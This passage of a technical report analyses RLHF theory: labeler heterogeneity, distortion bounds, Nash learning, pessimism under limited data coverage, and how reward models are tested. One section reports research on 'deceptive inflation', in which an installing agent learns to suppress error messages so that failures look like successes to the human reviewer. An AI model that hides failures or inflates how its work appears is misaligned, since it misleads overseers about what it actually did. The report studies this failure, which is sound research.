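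Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of weights. If utilities are linear and feature differences follow a normal distribution, the direction of the fitted weights is an average of people's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), so people who are unsure count more than people who are certain. Among the most certain people, how much each person counts falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence levels off, much as it would if each had one vote. The paper says that their influence vanishes, which is not quite right under its own assumptions.

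### Labelers who are not equally reliable

Suppose everyone shares the same true reward but some labelers are more careful than others. Half of them follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 3, and the other half with it multiplied by 0.3. When two responses differ by 1, 76% of all labelers pick the better one, and the log-odds are 1.17. When they differ by 2, 82% do, and the log-odds are 1.53. Doubling the true difference raises the log-odds by only 30%, so a mixture of logistic curves is not a logistic curve.

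The fit can still rank responses correctly despite this error. If the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in true reward and increases with it, a response with a higher reward has a higher average win rate. With equal sampling of pairs, the fitted ranking is then correct whatever the exact shape of the curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this curve the link function and notes that the logistic one corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the result to labelers with different values. The fit still ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because opinions differ much more about the response that explains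 the grant.

Best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, only requires the reward to rank responses correctly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences, which shrink when labelers are less consistent. If labelers are half as consistent on legal questions as on recipes, the same penalty weight keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on legal questions, even if improvements there matter just as much.

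The ranking itself can be wrong if people judge some pairs of responses more reliably than others. Suppose A is the best of three responses but technical and hard to judge. It beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B, which is easy to judge, beats C 90% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the average win rate is 57.5% for A and 67.5% for B, so the fitted reward puts B first. Voting theorists call an option like A, which beats every other one head to head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the possibility of missing a Condorcet winner among the known failures of the Borda count, which ranks options by average win rate.

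### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad these errors can get. They assume each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses one response over another with probability σ(κ × the difference in utility). (The paper writes β for κ, but this report uses β for the penalty weight.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons.

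Some loss is unavoidable. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

Gölz and colleagues suggest about 4.6 as a plausible value for κ. At that value, a person picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, and D is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons carry no information. Suppose 1% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.0043. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than chance, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.01, 2.34 times that of any other. But when there are many responses, a method that relies only on these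 comparisons has almost no chance of finding it.

The bounds for particular methods differ greatly:

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | KL limit, both responses drawn independently | KL limit, responses drawn as arbitrary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D², which is 5.5 at κ = 4.6; at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ | Can be unbounded for any κ |
| Nash learning | D | D | D |

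The exponential case has three responses, and nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. The fitted scores of A and B therefore depend almost entirely on how each does against C. But the reference policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from moving toward it, so the choice is effectively between A and B. B has the higher score because a tiny minority likes it very much, although A has a far higher average utility. This is a form of distribution shift that remains even with unlimited data.

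These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when the compared responses differ greatly from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is much closer to how developers of InstructGPT and similar models collected their data. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would bring all the ratios closer to one without changing anyone's choices.

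### Labelers who cannot see everything

Labelers may also not know which response is better for them. Someone comparing two summaries without rereading the post, for example, may not notice that one contains an invented detail. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a labeler who sees an agent's work only through partial observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then learns how good the work looks, so the policy it aims for maximises J_obs, the average apparent reward, instead of the true value J.

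Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the labeler overestimates a policy's results, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues follows almost immediately. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the labeler observes, and that no policy maximises both J_obs and J. The policy with the highest J_obs then has a lower J than the policy with the highest J, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. The paper calls the higher E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better partly by causing overestimates. It calls the lower E⁻ overjustification, because the policy gives up some real value to correct underestimates. Neither term implies intention.

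Their examples involve an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the person doesn't suspect this when the log is empty, hiding a failed installation scores better than showing it, so training favours it. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the person is too suspicious of an empty log, training favours a long, detailed log, even though people would rather not read one.

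Modelling the labeler's beliefs helps, but even when these beliefs are known exactly, some differences in reward may have no effect on the labeler's choices. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same to the labeler whether or not the agent had switched on the command that hides errors. Comparisons determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each is, so a reward function that strongly favours using the command can fit the data perfectly. Where no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

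Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They gave the method the labeler's exact beliefs, which developers would have to guess or estimate.

### Modelling the labelers as well as the responses

When labelers have different values, developers can model their preferences separately instead of pooling them. A reward model can take the labeler's identity or group as an input, or developers can learn several reward functions and assign people to them. Both approaches assume that the data are enough to tell people apart and that developers know whom they are serving when they use the model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of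 labelers, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Asking each person the same question several times reveals more about how strongly they feel, but any fixed number of repeats may be too few to rank the options by average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs pairs of populations whose answers have the same distribution but whose rankings by average utility are opposite. With d repeats per person, the distribution of answers depends only on the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities, and two populations can share all of these moments while differing in average utility.

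Models of individual preference are still fairly weak. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on pairs of generally good responses, only one of which met a particular user's stated needs. Without seeing the user's history, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Among models fine-tuned for the task, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 58% to 61%. Two methods designed for personalisation, GPO and VPL, reached 67% on two of the three subjects, but a third, PAL, was close to chance. The dataset has only one query per user, which puts methods that learn from several queries per user at a disadvantage.

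The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) needs less information. Developers name groups in advance, and these may overlap. The system has access to each user's group memberships. With one comparison per user, the algorithm learns a single policy whose distortion approaches the bound D for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, that group's distortion approaches one. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data, so covering a small group well requires data from many users overall. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a policy that did not account for groups.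 The theory still assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and that everyone is equally consistent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not use labelers' identities. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a wide distribution is a possible sign that hidden context matters. They tested it on a dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. For one version of the new model, the rate was 32% when they used its average score, but 13% when they used the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from using the bottom 1%, a cautious rule which assumes that developers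 want to avoid responses that any substantial group strongly dislikes.

### Learning preferences without a reward

Nash learning from human feedback drops the scalar reward. Developers fit a model of P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a person prefers response y to y′, and look for a policy that no permitted competitor beats on average:

max over π of min over π′ of E[ P(y ≻ y′) ], with y from π and y′ from π′.

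*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes this as a two-player constant-sum game. Its solution is an equilibrium policy that wins at least half the time against every permitted competitor. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, this approach allows cyclic preferences, which link functions applied to reward differences rule out.

In the cycle of A, B and C, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three, but one that chooses each response a third of the time wins at least half the time against any policy. The Nash solution does not depend on how often people compared each pair, provided that every preference probability is known accurately. In the example with the technical response, Nash learning picks A, the Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, the solution is a single response exactly when a Condorcet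 winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three responses.

Gölz and colleagues derive their guarantee from the equilibrium. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Converting that win rate into utilities introduces a factor of D. The proof for the Borda count uses this conversion twice, so its bound is D².

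Nash learning still accounts for how often people prefer one response to another, but not how strongly. In the Pell Grant example, A wins 60% of the time, so Nash learning always chooses A and average utility falls by 1.4, as it does with RLHF. Nash learning also assumes that win rates are the right thing to maximise and that the preference model is accurate for the pairs that come up in the game. The second assumption is demanding because there are many more pairs of responses than responses.

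### Estimators for a wrong preference model

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues keeps the scalar reward but chooses the one that agrees with as many of the observed choices as possible, regardless of how large the reward differences are. They prove that it recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. The usual fit can be biased even under this condition.

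In the Pell Grant example, the difference is 2.4 above the average for 60% of students and 3.6 below it for 40%. This distribution is not symmetric, and the sign estimator also picks A. In a simulation based on real users' data, which did not impose symmetry, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual fit. However, for linear rewards it recovers only the direction of the weights, so developers have to set the scale of the reward relative to the KL penalty in some other way. Its proven error bound also shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four.

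Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use "robust" in a different sense, for a method that reduces the variance of a misspecified reward model but not its bias. They first fit a more flexible preference model, which need not use a reward. They then draw extra responses from the reference policy, use the flexible model to predict how people would choose between them, and add these predictions to the ordinary reward model's loss, with a correction that keeps the expected loss the same. This assumes that developers know the policy that produced the compared responses. When the ordinary model is misspecified, the extra terms reduce the variance of the fitted reward and the regret of the resulting policy. On a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method's responses were preferred to those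 of nine other methods 53% to 98% of the time. Because the expected loss is unchanged, the method needs fewer comparisons but still converges, with unlimited data, to the same biased Bradley–Terry approximation as the ordinary fit.

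## How reward error becomes policy loss

Suppose again that one true reward r* lies behind everyone's choices, and r̂ is an estimate of it from a limited number of comparisons. Developers pick a policy π̂ because it scores well under r̂, but another policy π° may score higher under r*. How much true reward they lose by picking π̂ over π° depends on how wrong r̂ is about the two policies' responses, which can be very different from the responses people compared.

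### Regret as the sum of two errors

Adding and subtracting the two policies' values under the reward model splits the regret into three parts:

J(π°) − J(π̂) = [ J(π°) − Ĵ(π°) ] + [ Ĵ(π°) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

If π̂ has the highest Ĵ of all permitted policies, and π° is one of them, the middle part is zero or negative. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ [ J(π°) − Ĵ(π°) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

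So regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the comparison policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen policy. Suppose π° has a true value of 1.0 and a score of 0.8, while π̂ has a true value of 0.3 and a score of 0.9. The regret is 0.7, and the bound is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The arbitrary constants in the fitted reward cancel between the two brackets. If training stops before Ĵ reaches its maximum, the shortfall adds to the right-hand side. The inequality also holds when both the objective and the regret include the KL penalty, because the penalty is the same under either reward. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, define regret this way and list Xiong and colleagues (2024) among several groups with finite-sample guarantees for the penalised objective. They also show that noise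 added to reward learning to protect users' privacy contributes a separate term to the regret.

Overrating the chosen policy is usually more dangerous than underrating the comparison policy. The comparison policy is fixed in advance, so the reward model is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. The chosen policy is selected for its high score, which makes it more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. If 100 policies have the same true value and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is too high by about 0.25 on average. Training a language model searches through far more than 100 policies.

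### From the error on the data to the error on a policy

Let μ(y | x) be the distribution of the responses that people compared, and let e = r̂ − r* be the error of the reward model. The overrating of π̂ is the average of e over the responses of π̂. Weighting each response by its density ratio turns this into an average over the data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the ratio from the error:

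E_π̂[ e ] = E_μ[ (π̂/μ) · e ] ≤ √( E_μ[ (π̂/μ)² ] ) × √( E_μ[ e² ] ).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the data, which more comparisons can reduce. The factor before it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the data. If the density ratio never exceeds M, this factor is at most √M. The same argument bounds the underrating of π°, using the density ratio of π° instead of π̂.

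Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1. If the model is wrong by 0.1 on every response, no policy can have a larger error. If it is instead right on 99% of responses and overrates the other 1% by one point, the root-mean-square error is still √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A policy that puts all its probability on that 1% has a density ratio of 100 there, so the bound is √100 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the policy's actual error. An error of 10 on one response in 10,000 would also give a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

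Density ratios for text grow quickly with length because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If training makes each token of a 48-token summary 1.2 times as probable as in the data, the ratio for the whole summary is 1.2⁴⁸, or about 6,300, and its square root is about 80. If the policy produces responses that have zero probability under the data distribution, the ratio is infinite and this bound gives no guarantee.

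### What the data have to cover

Under **uniform coverage**, the density ratio is at most M for every permitted policy. Both errors are then at most √M times the error on the data, so simply maximising r̂ is safe once that error is small. But this condition is unrealistic for language. If a prompt has a million possible responses, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data, so a policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of at least a million.

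Uniform coverage is less demanding when the reward is linear in d features, because the data have to vary those features instead of containing every response. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) requires the compared responses to differ by a minimum amount in every direction of the feature space. In the notation used earlier, every eigenvalue of Σ, the average of v vᵀ over the compared pairs, must be at least some ξ > 0. If the reward differences on the data are then wrong by ε, the weights are wrong by at most ε/√ξ, which limits the error on every possible response.

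**Single-policy coverage** limits the density ratio only for π°. This bounds how much π° can be underrated but not how much π̂ can be overrated, so a method that relies on it has to prevent overrating in some other way. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees under single-policy coverage for general classes of reward functions.

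**Feature-level coverage**, which Zhu and colleagues use, also concerns a single policy but replaces the density ratio with features. Let m be the average feature vector of the policy's responses and u a fixed reference vector. Then define

cov(π) = √( (m − u)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − u) ).

This is the largest ratio of the average reward error on the policy's responses (relative to u) to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, over all possible errors in the weights. It therefore serves the same purpose as √M, but covers only errors that a linear reward model can make.

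The difference can be large. Suppose half of the comparisons are between a plain summary and a detailed one, and the other half are between a plain summary and a warm one. No summary in the data is both detailed and warm, so a policy that writes such summaries has an infinite density ratio. But if each feature is worth one unit when present and the plain summary is the reference, Σ has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and cov(π) is 2. The comparisons show the value of detail and the value of warmth separately, and a linear reward adds them. If warmth is irritating in a detailed summary, the sum is wrong, and the data contain no comparison that would show the error.

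Zhan and colleagues generalise this ratio by taking its largest value over all reward functions in the class being fitted. Their coefficient is no larger than Zhu and colleagues' when rewards are linear, but it can be as large as the square root of the density ratio when the class contains every possible function. A more flexible reward model is more likely to contain the true reward, but it can also be wrong in more ways on unfamiliar responses, so it may need data that more closely resemble the policy's responses.

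### A greedy policy that more data do not improve

Zhu and colleagues show in Theorem 3.9 why coverage of the best policy is not enough when developers simply maximise the fitted reward. Their example has one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights sum to zero.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
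|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them measure that feature's weight accurately. Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about the first feature's weight. The true reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, but labelers are noisy, so a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.

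If a₂ wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the length of θ allows. With a limit of 2 and a second weight near 0.1, the first weight is estimated at about 1.4, while its true value is −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁ or a₂, because both have the first feature, and gets at least 1 less reward than a₄ would give. For large n the expected regret is therefore about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

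Meanwhile the reward model's error on the data keeps falling as n grows. At n = 1,000 the mistaken comparison contributes only about 0.07 to the root-mean-square error. The bound on the fitted weights in Lemma 3.1 holds throughout. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The estimation error fell as n grew, but the greedy policy did not become good.

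The example is artificial, because developers would rarely compare one pair hundreds of times and another pair once. But a large dataset can easily contain features that appear in only a handful of comparisons, and labelers will misjudge some of those comparisons by chance. Maximising r̂ then favours the features whose reward it overestimates.

### Choosing a policy by a lower bound

Pessimism avoids this failure by ranking policies by a lower confidence bound on their value. Zhu and colleagues start from the set of all weights θ that lie within a distance f of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, where f is the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights. They then give each policy the lowest value that any weights in the set allow. Ignoring the small term λ, this is

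J_low(π) = (m − u) · θ̂ − f × cov(π),

and they choose the policy with the highest J_low. A policy with an estimate of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 1.0 scores 0.2, so it loses to one with an estimate of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

The proof uses the same decomposition as before, with J_low in place of Ĵ. Whenever the set contains the true weights, J_low is no higher than a policy's true value relative to u. The method therefore can't overrate the chosen policy, and only the underrating of π° remains. The true value of π° may be f × cov(π°) above its estimate, and its lower bound is f × cov(π°) below the estimate, so

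regret ≤ 2f × cov(π°), with f = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, with its constant written explicitly and λ omitted. The guarantee holds for any comparison policy and is strongest for those that the data cover well.

We take a₃ as the reference in the four-response example. Nobody compared a₄, but it differs from a₃ in the same way as a₁ differs from a₂, a pair that people compared n − 1 times. The coverage of a₄ is therefore √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. Whenever the set contains the true weights, the lower bounds on the rewards of a₁ and a₂ are no higher than their true values of −0.9 and −1, even if a₂ won its one comparison with a₃. The pessimistic policy therefore picks a₃ at first, losing only 0.1 in reward, and switches to a₄ once there are enough data to show that a₄'s reward is above zero.

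The reference vector u matters because comparisons measure only differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so the data contain no information about its weight. With u = 0, only the bound on θ limits the uncertainty about either response. Setting u to the second response's features cancels the shared feature, and the coverage of the first response is then at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting u to the most common feature vector in the data.

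Zhan and colleagues instead compare each policy with a reference distribution of responses. They keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, and choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference. If the reference is the distribution that produced the data, imitating the data has zero advantage under every reward function, so the largest worst-case advantage can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as that distribution whenever the true reward is among the functions kept. If the true reward belongs to the class and has a known range, the regret against any other policy is proportional to that policy's coverage and shrinks as 1/√n.

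Finding this policy exactly is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, so developers need approximations. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its starting model as one such approximation.

No method can do much better than pessimism on the worst problems. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.10 that for d > 6 and large enough n, every method has a regret of at least a constant times

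Λ √(d/n)

on some problem where the coverage of the best policy is at most Λ. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. Labelers compare the second response with the third very often, but the first with the third in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that involve the first response, which measure its reward to within roughly Λ√(d/n). If the first response is better or worse than the second by about this much, no method can reliably tell which, and it will choose wrongly on a substantial share of the prompts.

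The lower bound matches the upper bound in n, d and coverage, but it lacks the factor 1/γ because the rewards in its construction are so close together that nearly all comparisons are even. So it remains open whether the very large values of 1/γ reflect a real difficulty or just a loose proof of the upper bound.

### The bound at realistic sizes

For a reward model with 4,096 features, the factor before the coverage is √(4,096/n)/γ if we set the unspecified constant C to 1 and ignore log(1/δ) and the factor of 2. If no two responses differ in reward by more than 5, 1/γ is about 150, and the factor before the coverage is about 53 for 33,000 comparisons and 9.6 for a million. Regret is an average difference in reward, so it can't exceed 5 anyway. With coverage of 1, the bound falls below 5 only above 3.7 million comparisons, and guaranteeing regret of at most 0.5 takes about 370 million.

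If reward differences can be as large as 10, 1/γ rises to about 22,000, and the factor is about 7,800 for 33,000 comparisons and 1,400 for a million.

Most of this looseness comes from the worst-case γ. Replacing it with 0.14, the average of p(1 − p) for the InstructGPT labelers, lowers the factors to 2.5 and 0.46. This is a rough calculation, not a theorem, because the average could be much lower in some directions of the feature space. But it suggests that a project with a million comparisons could have a meaningful guarantee if its features were fixed and its reward were linear.

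A bound too loose to certify a policy can still help developers decide which data to collect. Suppose 33 out of 33,000 comparisons involve a summary padded with soothing phrases. To halve the uncertainty about padding, developers need four times as many comparisons that involve it. They can collect either 99 more chosen for this purpose or 99,000 more of the usual mixture. The formula for cov(π) uses features but no labels, so developers can compute it for a trained policy without asking anyone to judge its responses. A high value means the policy's score depends on features that people rarely compared, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

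### Tasks with many steps

When an agent acts repeatedly, a policy's value depends on both the rewards and the situations its actions lead to. If developers know how the environment responds, they can calculate which situations those will be. Otherwise they must estimate them from the data, and the estimate can be wrong where there is little data. This problem can arise in a conversation with a real user or a task in unfamiliar software, but not when the policy gives only a single response.

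Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to this case by considering all plausible environments as well as all plausible rewards, and choosing the policy with the best worst case over both. The regret bound gains a second term proportional to

H × r_max × C_P / √n,

where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest total reward and C_P measures how well the data cover the transitions that π° makes. C_P is the largest possible ratio between the average error in the predicted next state on the steps of π° and the root-mean-square error on the steps in the data. Even when the reward depends on a whole trajectory, meaning the complete sequence of situations and actions, only the individual steps of the environment need estimating.

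Nika and colleagues write the same two requirements as conditions on two matrices. The matrix for the reward contains the differences between the total features of compared trajectories, and the matrix for the transitions contains the features at each step. Their setting has several agents and an attacker who can alter a fraction of the data. When the data cover every direction, the bound on the damage is nearly proportional to this fraction. When the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, the bound grows with the square root of the fraction. Leaving constants aside, altering 1% of the data adds about 0.01 to the bound in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

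Coverage of rewards is harder with trajectories than with single steps. If a policy always takes an action that the data contain half the time, its density ratio is 2 at each step, but over 20 steps it can be 2²⁰, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that limiting the ratio at each step is not always enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps. In their worst cases, the regret stays above a constant no matter how many comparisons there are.

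This can happen in a two-step task. Suppose half of the trajectories in the data take action a twice and the other half take action b twice. The policy "a, then b" has a density ratio of 2 at each step, but its trajectory never appears in the data. The comparisons show only whether two a's are better than two b's, not which action is better at each step.

This problem disappears if the data policy chooses each action without regard to the earlier ones, because all four combinations then appear. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that both trajectories in a comparison come independently from the same policy and that its actions depend only on the current state. Under this assumption, coverage of the best policy at each step is enough. Their bound on the regret is of the order of

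H² √( C_sa / n ),

where C_sa is the largest density ratio at any step. The bound also contains constants that depend on how informative comparisons are over the full range of total rewards, and with a logistic model these probably grow quickly with H. The proof further assumes that the class of value functions fits the task well at every step.

Even with good coverage, a learner needs more data if it sees only judgements of whole trajectories. Ren and Xie prove that when these judgements are numerical scores, the number of trajectories any method needs must grow at least as fast as H⁴, compared with a lower bound of H³ when the learner sees the reward at each step. Their hard example has two actions, an entirely predictable environment and a density ratio of at most 2 at each step, so the extra factor of H comes from compressing many rewards into one number.

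Learning can require far more data if the score is not a sum. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the developers see only whether the whole trajectory succeeded. Ren and Xie prove that learning may then require on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps, or about a billion for 30 steps, again with a density ratio of at most 2 at each step.

Asking people to compare single actions instead avoids having to divide up a total. Zhan and colleagues also analyse this version, in which labelers judge each action by how well things would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Picking the action with the highest estimate works without pessimism if the data cover the situations that the best policy reaches and the actions available there, and if near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. The weakness of this approach is that labelers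 have to predict the consequences of each action.

In these tasks, learning from a fixed dataset requires more than coverage. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) lists a negative result in which learning can fail without further structure, even when the data cover every policy and the fitted class contains every policy's value function.

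### Reward models that learn their own features

Almost all of these guarantees for specific reward models assume fixed features. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a simple case in which the network must learn the relevant feature. A vector x of d independent normal variables represents a prompt and response together. The true reward is a polynomial, bounded above, in the component of x along one unknown direction θ*. The labels are noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, so the analysis does not cover the loss function that RLHF normally uses.

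The two-layer network is trained in two stages. In the first, training turns the neurons towards θ*, weighting each example by exp(label/β₁) so that highly rewarded examples count more. A randomly initialised neuron is almost perpendicular to θ*, with an alignment of about 1/√d. How fast the alignment improves depends on p, the lowest degree at which the training signal correlates with a polynomial in the component u = θ* · x. For p of at least 2, the number of examples needed to escape the random start grows roughly as d^(p−1).

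Weighting by reward can lower this degree. For example, the reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) has two equal peaks and is uncorrelated with u, u² and u³, so p is 4 and ordinary training needs about d³ examples. Exponential weighting brings in the square of the reward, which correlates with u², so p falls to 2 and about d examples are enough. For d = 1,000, this reduces the number of examples from a billion to a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons find the direction if β₁ is above a threshold that does not grow with d. If β₁ is too small, a few highly rewarded examples can dominate training before the network has found the right feature.

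In the second stage they freeze the neurons, fit the output layer and deploy the policy

π̂(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp( r̂(x)/β ),

which is the exact maximiser of the learned reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The density ratio then enters again. The loss due to errors in the reward model is at most

(2M_r/β) × D × (root-mean-square reward error on the weighted training data),

where M_r is the largest absolute value of the true reward in the region they consider. D is an average size of the density ratio between the training data and a path of policies that leads from the ideal policy to the learned one. The training data therefore have to cover the policies in between as well as the two endpoints. Unlike in the bound of Zhu and colleagues for nonlinear rewards, the error can become as small as desired as the network grows, the neurons align better and the data increase. The part due to limited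 data falls only with the fourth root of the number of examples, however, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

A smaller β concentrates the policy more on high rewards, but the gain is modest compared with the risk. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the ideal policy's average reward by about 0.05. In the most favourable version of the bound, which weights examples by their observed labels, halving β multiplies the part due to limited data by 2.6. Offsetting this takes about 45 times as many examples, even if D stays the same. When the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead, the bound can grow much faster as β falls. Higuchi and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much loss from reward error is acceptable, then choosing β from the values that keep the bound below that level.

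## Testing a reward model before optimising against it

A trained policy's regret depends on how wrong the reward model is about responses the policy generates during training. Before training, developers can test the reward model only on responses they already have. These tests identify bad reward models fairly reliably, but they are much worse at showing which of several decent ones will produce the best policy.

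### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest test is to set some comparisons aside before fitting and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. Even the true reward would not reach 100%, because labels are noisy. When labelers agree with one another 73% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, the highest possible accuracy is 84% if every pair is equally hard, but 73% if some pairs are coin flips and everyone agrees on the rest. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers outside their training groups, so they may have been about 3 or 14 points below the highest possible accuracy, depending on which case holds.

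Label noise also makes reward models look more alike. If 16% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of 84% and one that ranks 90% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 77%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 7 points.

A reward model's average accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties. A proprietary model predicted the winner for 87.5% of the mathematics pairs and 73.9% of the coding pairs, while a public one did so for 70.8% and 57.3%. There were only 195 coding pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the public model's coding accuracy runs from about 50% to 64%, and the model may have been little better than chance on those pairs.

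### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model is well calibrated, then among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, for example, that response wins about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects both accuracy and calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.25.

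Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fitted two Bradley–Terry models to a dataset in which several people had judged each pair. They trained one on the share of people who preferred each response and the other on the majority's choice alone. The majority-vote model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but slightly less accurate on a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). Its Brier score on the second benchmark was 0.295 against 0.236, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. Majority labels encourage overconfidence because they don't distinguish a narrow vote from a unanimous one. As with filtered labels, the inflated reward differences then weaken the KL penalty during policy training.

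### Random and systematic errors

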